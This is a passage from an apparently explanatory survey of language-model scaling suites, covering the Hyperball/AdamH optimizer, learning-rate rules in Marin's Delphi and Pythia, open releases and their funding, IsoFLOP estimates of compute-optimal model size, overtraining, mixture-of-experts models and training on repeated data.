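A builder can also check the training loss curves for signs of bad tuning. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) reports that the curves of models of different sizes fall onto a single curve after a simple normalization, if a suitable rule sets their hyperparameters. A model whose curve differs from the others may therefore be badly tuned.

### AdamH and the end of weight decay

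Delphi removes weight decay from the recipe. Its optimizer, AdamH, is Adam with a wrapper called Hyperball, which keeps the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) at its initial value throughout training. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) developed Hyperball as part of the Marin project and describe it in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*.

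With ordinary weight decay, the matrix W changes at step t according to

W_{t+1} = (1 − η_t λ) W_t − η_t u_t

where u_t is the update that Adam proposes. Hyperball replaces this with

W_{t+1} = R · Normalize(W_t − η_t R · Normalize(u_t))

where R is the norm of the initial matrix and Normalize divides a matrix by its own norm. The calculation has three parts:

1. Adam proposes an update, and Hyperball keeps only its direction.
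2. The matrix moves in the opposite direction by a distance of η_t R.
3. Hyperball rescales the result to norm R.

Delphi's reference learning rate of 0.0063 therefore moves the matrix by 0.63% of its norm at each step. A step at right angles to the matrix turns it by about 0.36 degrees.

Hyperball can drop weight decay because it directly sets how fast a weight matrix changes direction, which weight decay controls only indirectly. Modern networks contain normalization layers that rescale the signals passing through them, so doubling a weight matrix changes the output very little, and its direction is what matters. Without weight decay, noisy updates make the matrix grow, and an update of a given size then turns it less and less. Weight decay counteracts this growth, so the norm settles at a value proportional to √(η/λ), where the matrix turns at a speed that depends mainly on the product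 ηλ.

Wen and colleagues checked this account with two AdamW runs that had the same product of learning rate and weight decay. The first used a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.2, and the second used 0.004 and 0.1. The training losses were nearly identical, but the norms of the tracked matrices were about twice as large in the second run. If Adam's momentum setting was the usual 0.9, their formula gives a turning speed of about 0.65% per step for both runs, very close to Delphi's reference value.

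Hyperball's best-publicized gain is with Muon rather than Adam. On models with 1.2 billion parameters, the Hyperball version of Muon, called MuonH, reached losses for which AdamW would have needed 20–30% more tokens. For Muon with weight decay, the figure was only about 10%. There is less evidence for AdamH. In a public benchmark on a small fixed model, AdamW took 5,625 steps to reach a loss of 3.279, while AdamH reached 3.274 in 4,875 steps, 13% fewer.

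For a scaling suite, keeping the best learning rate stable across model sizes matters more than speed. Wen and colleagues trained networks of 4 to 512 layers and looked for the best learning rate at each depth. It varied by a factor of about 1.4 for AdamH and MuonH, compared with about 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon with weight decay. A second sweep, over widths from 128 to 2,048, also gave 1.4 for both AdamH and MuonH. The learning rates they tried were spaced a factor of 1.4 apart, so the sweeps could not have detected a smaller shift.

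These sweeps used unusual networks, either very narrow or only four layers deep. Every run used 10 billion tokens, so the sweeps don't show how to change the learning rate for a longer run. In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a 130-million-parameter model on 1 billion to 128 billion tokens, and MuonH beat ordinary Muon throughout. But they searched for the best learning rate again at each length, so the experiment compared the optimizers without testing transfer. In an earlier post, Wen, Dang and colleagues promised transfer "without retuning". The paper claims only that Hyperball improves transfer.

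Researchers are still working out why Hyperball helps. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) reports that Hyperball trails the ordinary optimizer early in training and overtakes it in the middle or later stages. The paper argues that a constant norm doesn't fully explain this pattern. Wen and colleagues saw a similar crossover as the learning rate decayed. The optimizers therefore probably account for some of the difference between a half-trained Delphi model and a half-trained model from an AdamW suite. *HyperTransfer* (2026) works out a step-by-step correspondence between an optimizer and its Hyperball version, including how to convert the learning rates.

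*Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) provides some independent support for paying attention to norms. Across thousands of experiments, the best combinations of learning rate and batch size left the output layer with the same norm, regardless of model or dataset size. That result concerns a different kind of norm, measured in one layer, so it doesn't establish that every matrix should stay at its initial Frobenius norm.

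### Delphi's learning rate, from 7 billion to 628 billion tokens

Delphi still needs a rule for training length. Marin describes its rules as "Complete(d)P-style" and multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. Marin's *About Delphi* gives 628.17 billion tokens for the largest run. The correction is

(2.5 / 628.17)^0.3 ≈ 0.19

so a run of this length uses about a fifth of the learning rate that the same model and batch size would get for 2.5 billion tokens. Complete(d)P's own exponent of 0.5 would give 0.063, a third as much.

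Batch size has the opposite effect. Marin's figures for tokens and steps imply batches of 2,048 sequences for the largest run and 32 for the grid model with 6.7 billion parameters, compared with the recipe's reference batch size of 64. If Delphi keeps Complete(d)P's square-root rule for batch size, the peak learning rates of the two runs are as follows.

| Run | Steps | Factor for tokens | Factor for batch size | Peak learning rate |
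|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B parameters, 7B tokens | 53,131 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.0033 |
| 25B parameters, 628B tokens | 74,883 | 0.19 | 5.66 | 0.0068 |

The largest run would have the higher learning rate of the two, despite training on 90 times as many tokens. With an exponent of 0.5, the learning rates would be 0.0027 and 0.0022. The choice of exponent therefore matters most for the largest models, where a mistake harms a forecast most and retraining costs the most.

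Delphi's exponent of 0.3 is plausible but far from settled. Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, found that the best learning rate falls as training gets longer, following a power law. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that the exponents in that paper ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on model size, which puts Delphi's at the bottom of the range. Delphi also uses a different optimizer and schedule from the Complete(d)P experiments, and either could change the best exponent. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports an exponent of 0.35 for tokens in a later fit for Marin's mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. In that fit, the learning rate also falls by about a fifth each time width doubles, even though the models use Hyperball.

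Before Delphi, Marin had seen the limits of transferring settings between model sizes. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* calls an early trial of μP for scaling laws "not worth it compared to our heuristic version". When Marin scaled up the recipe of its 8-billion-parameter model to 32 billion, training went roughly as expected for about 70,000 steps, though with many more sudden jumps in the loss. It then became unstable. The team had seen fewer jumps in trials at 70 billion parameters, so size alone can't explain them.

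Delphi's learning rate rises linearly for the first 10% of the run, stays constant for the next 70%, and falls linearly to zero over the last 20%. The largest run therefore warmed up for about 63 billion tokens, and the 6.7-billion-parameter grid model for 0.7 billion. Setting the warmup as a share of the run avoids Kaplan's problem, since no run can end before its warmup does. It also suits large grid models trained on few tokens better than a warmup of one token per parameter, which would have taken up nearly all of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's training.

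Each run in the grid has its own complete schedule. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found further evidence that a checkpoint from a longer run is a poor substitute for a complete shorter run. They compared 4,842 step-shaped schedules at five training lengths, and the best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one.

Delphi's accurate forecast for its largest run suggests that the learning rate wasn't badly wrong at that scale, because a bad one would probably have pushed the loss off the predicted curve. But an accurate forecast doesn't mean the settings were the best available. If every model in the suite were slightly mistuned to a similar degree, the losses could still follow a smooth curve, but they would be higher than with better settings.

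### Pythia's simpler approach

Biderman and colleagues used a fixed batch of about 2 million tokens for every Pythia model. All the models therefore took 143,000 steps, which makes it easy to study training by comparing their checkpoints at the same step. However, the batch is much larger than developers would normally choose for the smallest models. This probably did little harm, since even those models trained for far more steps than Kaplan's small ones.

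Pythia's peak learning rate fell with model size, from 0.001 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.00012 for the 12-billion one. These values are close to those OpenAI published for GPT-3 models of similar size. The roughly eightfold fall also looks reasonable against the rule that Porian and colleagues later fitted, which gives a fall of about sevenfold for models trained at 20 tokens per parameter. But the suite has only one learning rate for each size, so if a model is slightly off the trend, a researcher can't tell from the suite alone whether the cause is its size or its tuning.

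## What is released and who pays for it

Developers use "open" for releases ranging from a model's weights alone to a full record of its training. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code. By this definition, Alibaba's Qwen models have open weights, while Pythia, OLMo and Marin's models are open source. Scaling researchers often need more than this, because many of their questions are about what happens during training.

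### What each part of a release allows

An outsider with only the final weights can measure a model's loss on any text and compare models of different sizes. Dey and colleagues used only these weights to compare six Pythia models with their own scaling curve. Researchers need checkpoints to learn how a model reached its final loss.

EleutherAI saved each Pythia model once before training, ten times in the first 512 steps (at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on) and then every 1,000 steps. The early checkpoints are close together because a model changes fastest at the start. Later ones are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so a researcher who finds a skill in one checkpoint but not the one before can't tell exactly when the model learned it. Saving more often would take a lot more storage, and the suite's 2,464 checkpoints already fill about 15 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

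The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) followed Pythia's approach in a suite it released on 30 November 2026. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the suite's five models have 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and a total of 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2 suggests that researchers resume training from these checkpoints or compare training methods from the same starting point. Resuming a run exactly requires the optimizer's state as well as the model's weights, because Adam bases each update on running averages from earlier steps.

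The order of the training data shows what a model had been trained on by each checkpoint. EleutherAI published tools that rebuild Pythia's batches, so a researcher can list the roughly 2 million tokens used at any training step. If a model can reproduce a passage, the researcher can find how often and how recently the passage had appeared before each checkpoint. Without the order, the researcher could only count the passage's total appearances in the dataset.

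A team can make the order of its training data recoverable without storing it. For its 32-billion-parameter model, Marin first computed the order with the formula p(x) = (ax + b) mod N, where N is the number of blocks of data and a has no factor in common with N. With N = 10, a = 3 and b = 0, the model reads blocks 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4 and 7. Anyone who knows N, a and b can rebuild the sequence. But if a is very small or very large, the model reads neighbouring blocks, which often contain similar text, one after another. Late in the run, the training loss moved to a different level while the validation loss stayed steady. Marin attributed this to the shuffle and switched to a Feistel permutation, which scrambles the position numbers more thoroughly and is just as easy to recompute.

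Training code lets outsiders add their own runs. Delphi's recipe code turns a compute budget into a model configuration, and its data pipelines produce the same training mix each time from three public datasets. With both, another team could train the model sizes that Marin skipped at 10^22 FLOPs and check whether Marin chose the best size.

Code doesn't always match what happened during a run, and logs help show the differences. Marin's 32-billion-parameter run started with batches of 8,192 sequences, dropped to 7,680 when the team had to divide the work among three groups of chips, and later returned to 8,192. The team also accidentally switched off a safeguard against oversized updates for several thousand steps.

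Marin published the data behind every figure in its Delphi write-up. Each row links to the log of the run it came from, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's description of one grid model. A reader who doubts a point on a graph can check the log to see whether the loss jumped during training. For Llama 3, Czech and colleagues had to read the losses off a figure and had no logs to check them against.

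Repeat runs with different seeds show how much of a difference between models could be due to chance. Delphi has three such runs at each of two budgets, which give only a rough estimate of how much the loss varies between seeds. If the losses are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation, based on three runs, extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it.

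Published evaluation results save outsiders from having to test every model themselves, and evaluation code shows how the team prompted the models. Marin scores every Delphi run with the same code it uses for outside models such as Qwen 3 and OLMo 2. This matters because scores can depend heavily on how the prompts are worded. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an early version of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model with one standard prompt format, but did much better with another.

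### What breaks a release

Pythia and Cerebras-GPT were trained on the Pile, a dataset from EleutherAI. About 12% of the training mix was Books3, the text of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate library. In 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, used copyright notices to force copies of the Pile offline.

Researchers can still download the weights of both families, along with Pythia's checkpoints and code. EleutherAI has also distributed Pythia's training data separately, as tokenized and shuffled files. Anyone with those files can still look up a batch or repeat a run, but the files contain the same books, so another complaint could lead to their removal too. Other people have circulated versions of the Pile without the disputed parts. Those are good enough for many experiments, but not for reproducing Pythia exactly.

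Cerebras-GPT is harder to reproduce because it used a different tokenizer. A team could turn Pythia's tokens back into text and tokenize it again, but would still need Cerebras's data order. The Pile's removal also affects newer suites, because Dey and colleagues measured their losses on its test text, and a team without that text can't place its own models on their curve. EleutherAI later helped to build the Common Pile from openly licensed and public-domain text, which should be less vulnerable to such complaints. But it is a different dataset, so it can't replace the Pile in a reproduction.

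Marin accepts that its training data may shrink over time. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the pipeline behind Marin's latest large model, which draws on 152 open datasets. Marin's code downloads each dataset from its original source, pinned to a particular version where possible, and Marin doesn't publish copies. Creators therefore keep control of their work, and anything they withdraw also disappears from later rebuilds. One source, Stack v3, is a collection of computer code that Hugging Face updates as programmers opt out, so each new download may be slightly smaller than the last. Held acknowledges that this approach prevents exact reproduction and considers the tradeoff necessary. Delphi's pipelines have the same weakness, since they give the same result only while their three source datasets stay unchanged.

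A rebuild can also differ from the original because the team fixed a bug. Marin traced the poor GSM8K score to a mathematics dataset that contained GSM8K's test questions. The team had already changed its code to drop the file, but the training run used an older copy saved on the cluster, so anyone who ran the corrected code would train on clean data and get a different model. The leaked questions lowered the score because they lacked the calculator tags in the standard prompts, and after training on them the model gave those tags a low probability. Marin discarded that final phase of training and repeated it with a cleaner mix and the new shuffle, which raised the GSM8K score from 54.7% to 69.1%.

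Even a suite that stays fully available goes out of date. Ai2 points out that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU and has a context window of only 2,048 tokens. The Olmicro models have context windows of up to 64,000 tokens. They were also trained on far more data, roughly 1,500 to 1,900 tokens per parameter, so they are better suited to studying today's overtrained small models than compute-optimal training.

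### Publishing before the results exist

EleutherAI released Pythia as a finished suite, whereas Marin works in public from the start. Marin records its experiments as issues on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the team can post a hypothesis and configuration before there is a result. Readers can follow the run in live logs and check that a forecast came before the result. Failed runs stay on the record.

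Marin trained its 32-billion-parameter model in public, so outsiders could watch its loss jump and see failed fixes that a release after the fact might have left out. Some told the team that the run was doomed, while others thought the jumps looked acceptable. Luca Soldaini, then an OLMo researcher at Ai2, suggested skipping unusually large updates, as OLMo's code did. Such measures made the jumps smaller but didn't stop them. When the run became unstable, Marin rebuilt the optimizer's state and then changed the optimizer, but neither worked. The team finally added QK-norm, which normalizes the signals that attention compares. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the jumps stopped.

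Marin also publishes unremarkable results. Its list of selected experiments includes three attempts to improve the last phase of training with reformatted text, from Wikipedia, arXiv and Stack Exchange, that made no major difference. Such entries can save another team from repeating the work. But Marin curates the list by hand, and many entries have no stated conclusion, so the list is not a reliable basis for estimating how often the team's ideas fail.

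Working in public also leaves a scattered record, whereas Pythia's readers can start with a single paper. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) announced Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter Marin model, before its full technical report was ready. The information needed to reproduce the model was already public, but readers had to look for it on GitHub and in Discord chats. Open Athena, the non-profit that now houses Marin, recommends a special tool for querying the project's records.

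Fixing problems during a run makes sense for a team that wants the best possible model, but it would spoil a scaling suite. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model changed architecture halfway through training, so its final loss would be a poor point on a scaling curve. Marin also made changes while training its latest model, a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters. Open Athena published a loss forecast near the start of that run, and Dial marks a later update to the data mix on its loss curve. Pretraining finished on 5 November 2026.

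### Who pays for Marin

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024. Google's TPU Research Cloud, which gives researchers access to its AI chips, supplied the computing for the first models. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) recalls starting the 32-billion-parameter run on spare chips that Google could reclaim at any time, with one full-time employee to look after it. By the end of the run, the project had more or less reached the limit of what one person could do with borrowed chips.

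Marin joined the non-profit Open Athena in 2025 and had ten full-time staff within about a year. Open Athena now employs all of Marin's full-time engineers. Four founders, including David Siegel and Jeff Hammerbacher, set up Open Athena in 2024 to bring frontier AI capabilities to academic researchers.

In September 2026, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a gift of computing from the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation but did not state its value. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Hall says the gift supports Marin's computing for the coming year. To use it, the team had to move its whole training system from Google's chips to Nvidia's.

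Large runs are beyond most academic budgets. Delphi's largest run would take almost 16 years on one chip that sustains 2 × 10^14 FLOPs per second, or about six days on a thousand of them. Small suites are much cheaper. Ai2 pretrained the smallest Olmicro model in about a day on eight Nvidia chips and the largest in about a week on 128, which is over a hundred times as much chip time.

### OLMo after the departures

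Ai2 had a larger staff and longer-standing funding than Marin, but its position also became uncertain in 2026. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that the cost of extreme-scale open model research was "extraordinary" and that such research was hard for a non-profit to do. He also said that work on OLMo would continue and that Ai2's 2026 programs were fully funded.

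Unnamed sources in GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* linked the departures partly to changes in Ai2's funding. Ai2's main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen planned before his death. The sources said the fund was replacing its general annual support with grants for specific proposals, and would probably favour practical applications over open foundation models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that the fund was still developing its strategies.

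At least ten people from Ai2, including Soldaini, joined Microsoft. GeekWire said the group included the core of the OLMo team. By June, people in the field were discussing the end of OLMo pretraining.

Ai2 is still pretraining models. In October it released Olmo-core 3, a redesigned system for training large mixture-of-experts models, and in November it released Olmicro. Training the largest Olmicro model from scratch on more than 5 trillion tokens was a serious pretraining effort, but the model has less than a tenth as many parameters as the largest OLMo 2 model. The new training system suggests that Ai2 wants to build large models again, though it may not have the staff or money to do so.

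Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation also support Ai2 through a five-year, $152 million project. Taken with the Huang gift and Google's chips, this leaves both Marin and Ai2 heavily reliant on companies that sell AI computing, or on the people who lead them. Chipmakers have a commercial reason to help more people train models, so their support could last, but their priorities could also change for reasons unrelated to the value of a scaling suite.

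Existing suites stay useful without further funding because anyone can copy the weights, but building new suites and keeping old code and data pipelines running takes money. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert, who has also left the institute, describes its best work as research infrastructure and recalls meeting many graduate students who were building on Olmo. Those students have no contract with Ai2 and no say in its budget, so if its main funder prefers applied projects, they can keep studying the models they have but may have to look elsewhere for the next large one.

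## Finding the compute-optimal size and token count

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) lists three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used to find the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens. They trained fixed model sizes on different numbers of tokens, compared IsoFLOP curves, and fitted the whole loss formula at once. Marin built both of its dense suites around the IsoFLOP method.

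### The IsoFLOP procedure

Czech and colleagues describe the method in three steps:

1. Choose several compute budgets. At each budget C, train models of different sizes, and give a model with N parameters C/6N tokens.
2. At each budget, fit a parabola to loss against log N. Its lowest point is the estimated best size, N*.
3. Fit a straight line to log N* against log C. Its slope is the exponent of a power law for the best size, and the best token count follows from D* = C/6N*.

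Hoffmann's constants can stand in for real training runs in an example. At a budget of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, they predict losses of 2.621, 2.580, 2.580, 2.621 and 2.701 for models with 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters. If x is the base-2 logarithm of the size in billions, the best-fitting parabola is

L = 0.0203x² + 0.0202x + 2.580

The parabola's minimum is at x = −0.50, or 0.71 billion parameters. The formula's exact optimum is 0.70 billion, so the parabola works well here. Czech and colleagues show that it can be noticeably biased with other grids and exponents. With 100 times the compute, the best size is about eight times larger, so the slope is log 8 / log 100, or 0.45.

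Models far from the minimum also affect the estimate. If poor tuning made the smallest model's loss 0.02 too high in the example, the fitted minimum would move from 0.71 to 0.78 billion parameters. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar risk in Marin's 2025 IsoFLOP models. The team's recipe aimed for about 65,000 steps per run, but for some small models with large token budgets it gave learning rates above 0.01, which made the loss jump. The team cut the batch size for those runs and thinks they are probably not well tuned. It expects little harm because these models are far from compute-optimal, but the minimum of a parabola fitted to every point would still shift towards larger models.

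### The optimum from the loss formula

A team that has fitted the full formula can calculate the optimum directly. Replacing D with C/6N leaves the loss as a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Making the model 1% larger lowers the size penalty by about α percent. It also leaves compute for about 1% fewer tokens, which raises the data penalty by about β percent. At the best size the two effects cancel. Solving for N and D gives

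N* = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The two exponents add up to 1 because N × D has to grow in proportion to compute. With Hoffmann's constants, they are 0.45 for N and 0.55 for D, so with ten times the compute, the optimal model has 2.8 times the parameters and trains on 3.5 times the tokens.

The exponent for model size has β, the data exponent, in its numerator because when β is large, a modest increase in tokens shrinks the data penalty a lot, and most of the extra compute can go into a bigger model. If α and β are equal, N and D grow in proportion, so the optimal number of tokens per parameter stays constant. Otherwise, the ratio changes as the compute budget grows. With Hoffmann's constants, it is 40 at 10^20 FLOPs and 78 at 10^23.

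Small differences between fits lead to large differences in predictions over a long extrapolation. Czech and colleagues refitted 217 of Hoffmann's runs, all below 10^21 FLOPs, and got α = 0.351 and β = 0.459. Those values imply about 20 tokens per parameter at 10^20 FLOPs but only 8 at 10^23, a tenth of what the original constants imply.

### How far the optimum depends on the data

Marin's 2025 models were designed for comparing datasets. Held and colleagues trained them on three corpora: the Common Pile, DCLM (filtered web pages), and Nemotron-CC (web pages mixed with synthetic rewrites). They used budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs and the same recipe throughout, so any consistent difference between the three optima should come from the text. Held and colleagues used the models mainly to study how gaps between different kinds of test text change with compute.

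DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made a similar comparison using two versions of its own dataset and the public OpenWebText2. Czech and colleagues list DeepSeek's exponents in a collection of published results, along with those for a transformer (the standard language-model design) from Ai2's OLMo project.

| Developer and data | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Parameters with 10× compute | Tokens with 10× compute |
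|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, early dataset | 0.450 | 0.550 | 2.8× | 3.5× |
| DeepSeek, later dataset | 0.524 | 0.476 | 3.3× | 3.0× |
| DeepSeek, OpenWebText2 | 0.578 | 0.422 | 3.8× | 2.6× |
| Ai2, OLMo transformer | 0.458 | 0.542 | 2.9× | 3.5× |

DeepSeek's lowest and highest exponents for N differ by 0.128. If two teams extrapolated from the same optimum to 1,000 times the compute, one with each exponent, they would choose models that differed in size by a factor of 2.4. Changing the architecture can shift the exponent almost as much. When Ai2 replaced the transformer with a recurrent design, its exponent for N rose from 0.458 to 0.554.

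Cleaning the text also changes the optimum. Researchers trained over 2,000 models on 23 datasets deduplicated, filtered or rewritten in different ways, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters varied by orders of magnitude. Some of that spread may come from the fitting, since two fits to Hoffmann's runs can differ widely. Still, a developer with an unusual dataset has good reason to run a small IsoFLOP grid instead of relying on 20 tokens per parameter.

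Delphi's optimum is close to that rule at large budgets. Marin used 16 tokens per parameter at 10^22 FLOPs and about 25 at 10^23. If both ratios came from the same fit, its exponents are roughly 0.41 for N and 0.59 for D, and the best ratio rises by about half with each tenfold increase in compute. These figures are rough because Marin has to round each model to a practical width and depth.

The choice between 20 and 25 tokens per parameter makes little practical difference. At 10^23 FLOPs, a ratio of 20 would mean about 29 billion parameters and 577 billion tokens, compared with 25 billion and 628 billion at Marin's ratio of 25. If 20 were the true optimum, training at 25 would waste about 0.4% of the compute, judging by Hoffmann's exponents.

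### The cost of leaving the optimum

With the standard formula, the proportion of extra compute needed to make up for a wrong model size depends only on α and β, not on the budget. The next table uses Hoffmann's exponents to show what models of other sizes would need to match the loss of a compute-optimal model.

| Model size | Tokens needed | Training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the optimum | 0.57× | 1.13× |
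| Half | 2.4× | 1.21× |
| A third | 5.3× | 1.8× |
| A quarter | 11.5× | 2.9× |
| A fifth | 26× | 5.3× |

Moderate errors in model size require little extra compute, but the extra compute rises steeply once the model is less than about half the best size. A model less than about a tenth of the best size can't reach the same loss on any amount of text, because its size penalty alone is too large. The steep part of the curve depends heavily on the fit. With the exponents from Czech and colleagues' refit, a half-size model needs 1.3 times the compute and a quarter-size model needs about ten times.

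Results for two of Pythia's models are close to the table's estimates. According to the curve that Dey and colleagues fitted to their own models, a model about three times the size of Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model could have reached the same loss with about half the compute. Pythia's 410-million-parameter model used about three times as much compute as a model on the curve would have needed. The ratio of tokens to parameters doesn't explain all of the extra compute, since even Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model, at 25 tokens per parameter, used about 8% more than the curve implies. The 70-million-parameter model used about 30 times as much compute as the curve implies, far more than the table suggests, perhaps because most of its parameters are embeddings.

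Czech and colleagues use the same idea to estimate how much compute a large run wastes, meaning how much more it uses than an ideally split run would need to reach the same loss. For Llama 3's flagship budget, they estimate that training on 60% too many tokens would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. Hoffmann's exponents give almost the same share, 6.7%.

A 2024 testbed of 104 models covers overtraining more systematically. Researchers trained the models, which have 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three datasets with many different token counts. They fitted a scaling law that covers both model size and overtraining. They used runs with 300 times less compute to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the amount that the 20-to-1 rule recommends. They made a similar prediction for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained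 at the 20-to-1 ratio.

A developer can therefore estimate how much overtraining will raise the loss before starting a run. For the 1.4-billion-parameter run, Hoffmann's constants imply a loss about 0.03 nats higher than the lowest possible with the same compute, while Czech and colleagues' refit implies a loss about 0.09 nats higher.

### Why developers overtrain anyway

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that overtraining lets a developer use a smaller model without losing performance, and the smaller model takes less compute to run. During inference, the compute per token is roughly proportional to model size when the text is short, but attention adds more when the text is long.

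The table above shows roughly when a smaller model saves compute overall. A half-size model needs 21% more compute to train but half as much for each token processed in use. Its total compute is lower once users have processed about 1.25 times as many tokens as the compute-optimal model would have trained on. For a model like Delphi's largest, that is about 800 billion tokens, which a popular product could easily exceed. A third-size model uses less total compute than the half-size one once users have processed about ten times the optimal model's training tokens.

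Marin warns that Delphi's compute-optimal recipe may not suit models that will be used heavily. Czech and colleagues note that developers often still train the largest models in frontier families close to the compute-optimal ratio, so estimating the optimum accurately matters most for those models.

The case for overtraining gets stronger when a model makes several attempts at each problem. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, count training and repeated sampling in one compute budget. They measure success by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and choose the model size, training tokens and number of attempts together. A smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute, which favours overtraining.

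Overtraining may also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, which the loss doesn't measure. Most developers fine-tune a model after its main training, for example to teach it to follow instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-1B trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, the version trained on more tokens scored over 2% lower on standard benchmarks. Both versions had trained on more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, so the result is weak evidence about milder overtraining.

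### Mixture-of-experts models

Because a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, for each token, it can hold far more parameters than a dense model with the same compute per token. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, fitted separate rules for the best split in dense and MoE models. They work at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, and trained both kinds on the same data. Their MoE used 4 of its 64 experts for each token, plus one that was always active. The best token counts were

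Dense: D* = 15.26 × C^0.4578

MoE: D* = 5.223 × C^0.4905

The next table shows what these rules imply, with parameter counts calculated from C = 6ND. For the MoE, N counts only the active parameters.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Type | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^20 | Dense | 1.4 billion | 36 billion | 26 |
| 3 × 10^20 | MoE | 0.9 billion | 58 billion | 67 |
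| 10^23 | Dense | 32 billion | 516 billion | 16 |
| 10^23 | MoE | 17 billion | 1 trillion | 60 |

At both budgets, the best MoE has fewer active parameters and trains on more text. Tian and colleagues think the extra capacity in the inactive experts lets a model with less compute per token make use of a larger dataset. The rows for 10^23 FLOPs are less certain because the largest experiments behind the rules used about 3 × 10^20 FLOPs.

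Marin's first large MoE is very close to the last row. Dial reports that it had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and trained on 1 trillion tokens with about 10^23 FLOPs. Marin's next two MoE models trained on far more tokens per active parameter. Snowball used about the same compute as the first model, but had 2 billion active parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens, or roughly 5,000 per active parameter. The other has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and trained on 18 trillion tokens, or about 780 per active parameter. Compute-optimality was one of six influences on that model's size. Another was the team's goal of finishing by December, which left about 80 days for training on 768 Nvidia chips.

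The best degree of sparsity also depends on the task. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), models that used a smaller share of their experts did better on question answering at equal compute, while denser models did better on mathematical reasoning. A developer who chose the sparsity by average loss would not see this difference.

### Repeated data

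All these rules assume that a developer can always find new text. If the supply is fixed, the developer can still use extra compute to train a bigger model or to go through the same text again. The standard formula can't compare these options properly because it treats repeated tokens like new ones and always predicts a lower loss for a bigger model. But a big model trained repeatedly on a small dataset can overfit, meaning it memorizes that text and gets worse on anything else.

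Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, use a longer formula. U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes through them, and M is the number of models whose predictions are averaged:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ − F/(N^ν U^ε R^ρ) × (1 − 1/M)^μ

The term with P is the overfitting penalty. It is zero for a single pass and grows with more passes or a bigger model. The last term is the gain from averaging several models, and it is zero when there is only one. The other Greek letters are fitted exponents.

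Under this law, the best model size and the best number of passes both keep growing with compute, even though the dataset doesn't. The result depends on tuning. Vegesna and colleagues found that the best weight decay rises steeply with both model size and the number of passes. Earlier laws for repeated data, which kept weight decay fixed, predict that loss eventually rises as compute increases. In tests at up to 16 times the compute used for the fit, the new tuning rules gave losses within 0.01 nats of the best.

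For a dataset of 5 trillion tokens, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model of 250 billion parameters. At 10^29 FLOPs, the new law gives nearly 7,000 times as many, counted across all the averaged models. That number is highly speculative because some of the tuning rules come from experiments on 50 million unique tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the dataset in the forecast. The direction is more believable than the number. It reverses the usual advice for small models, since a developer with limited text but ample compute should train a model much larger than the 20-to-1 rule suggests.

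## How fitted scaling laws go wrong

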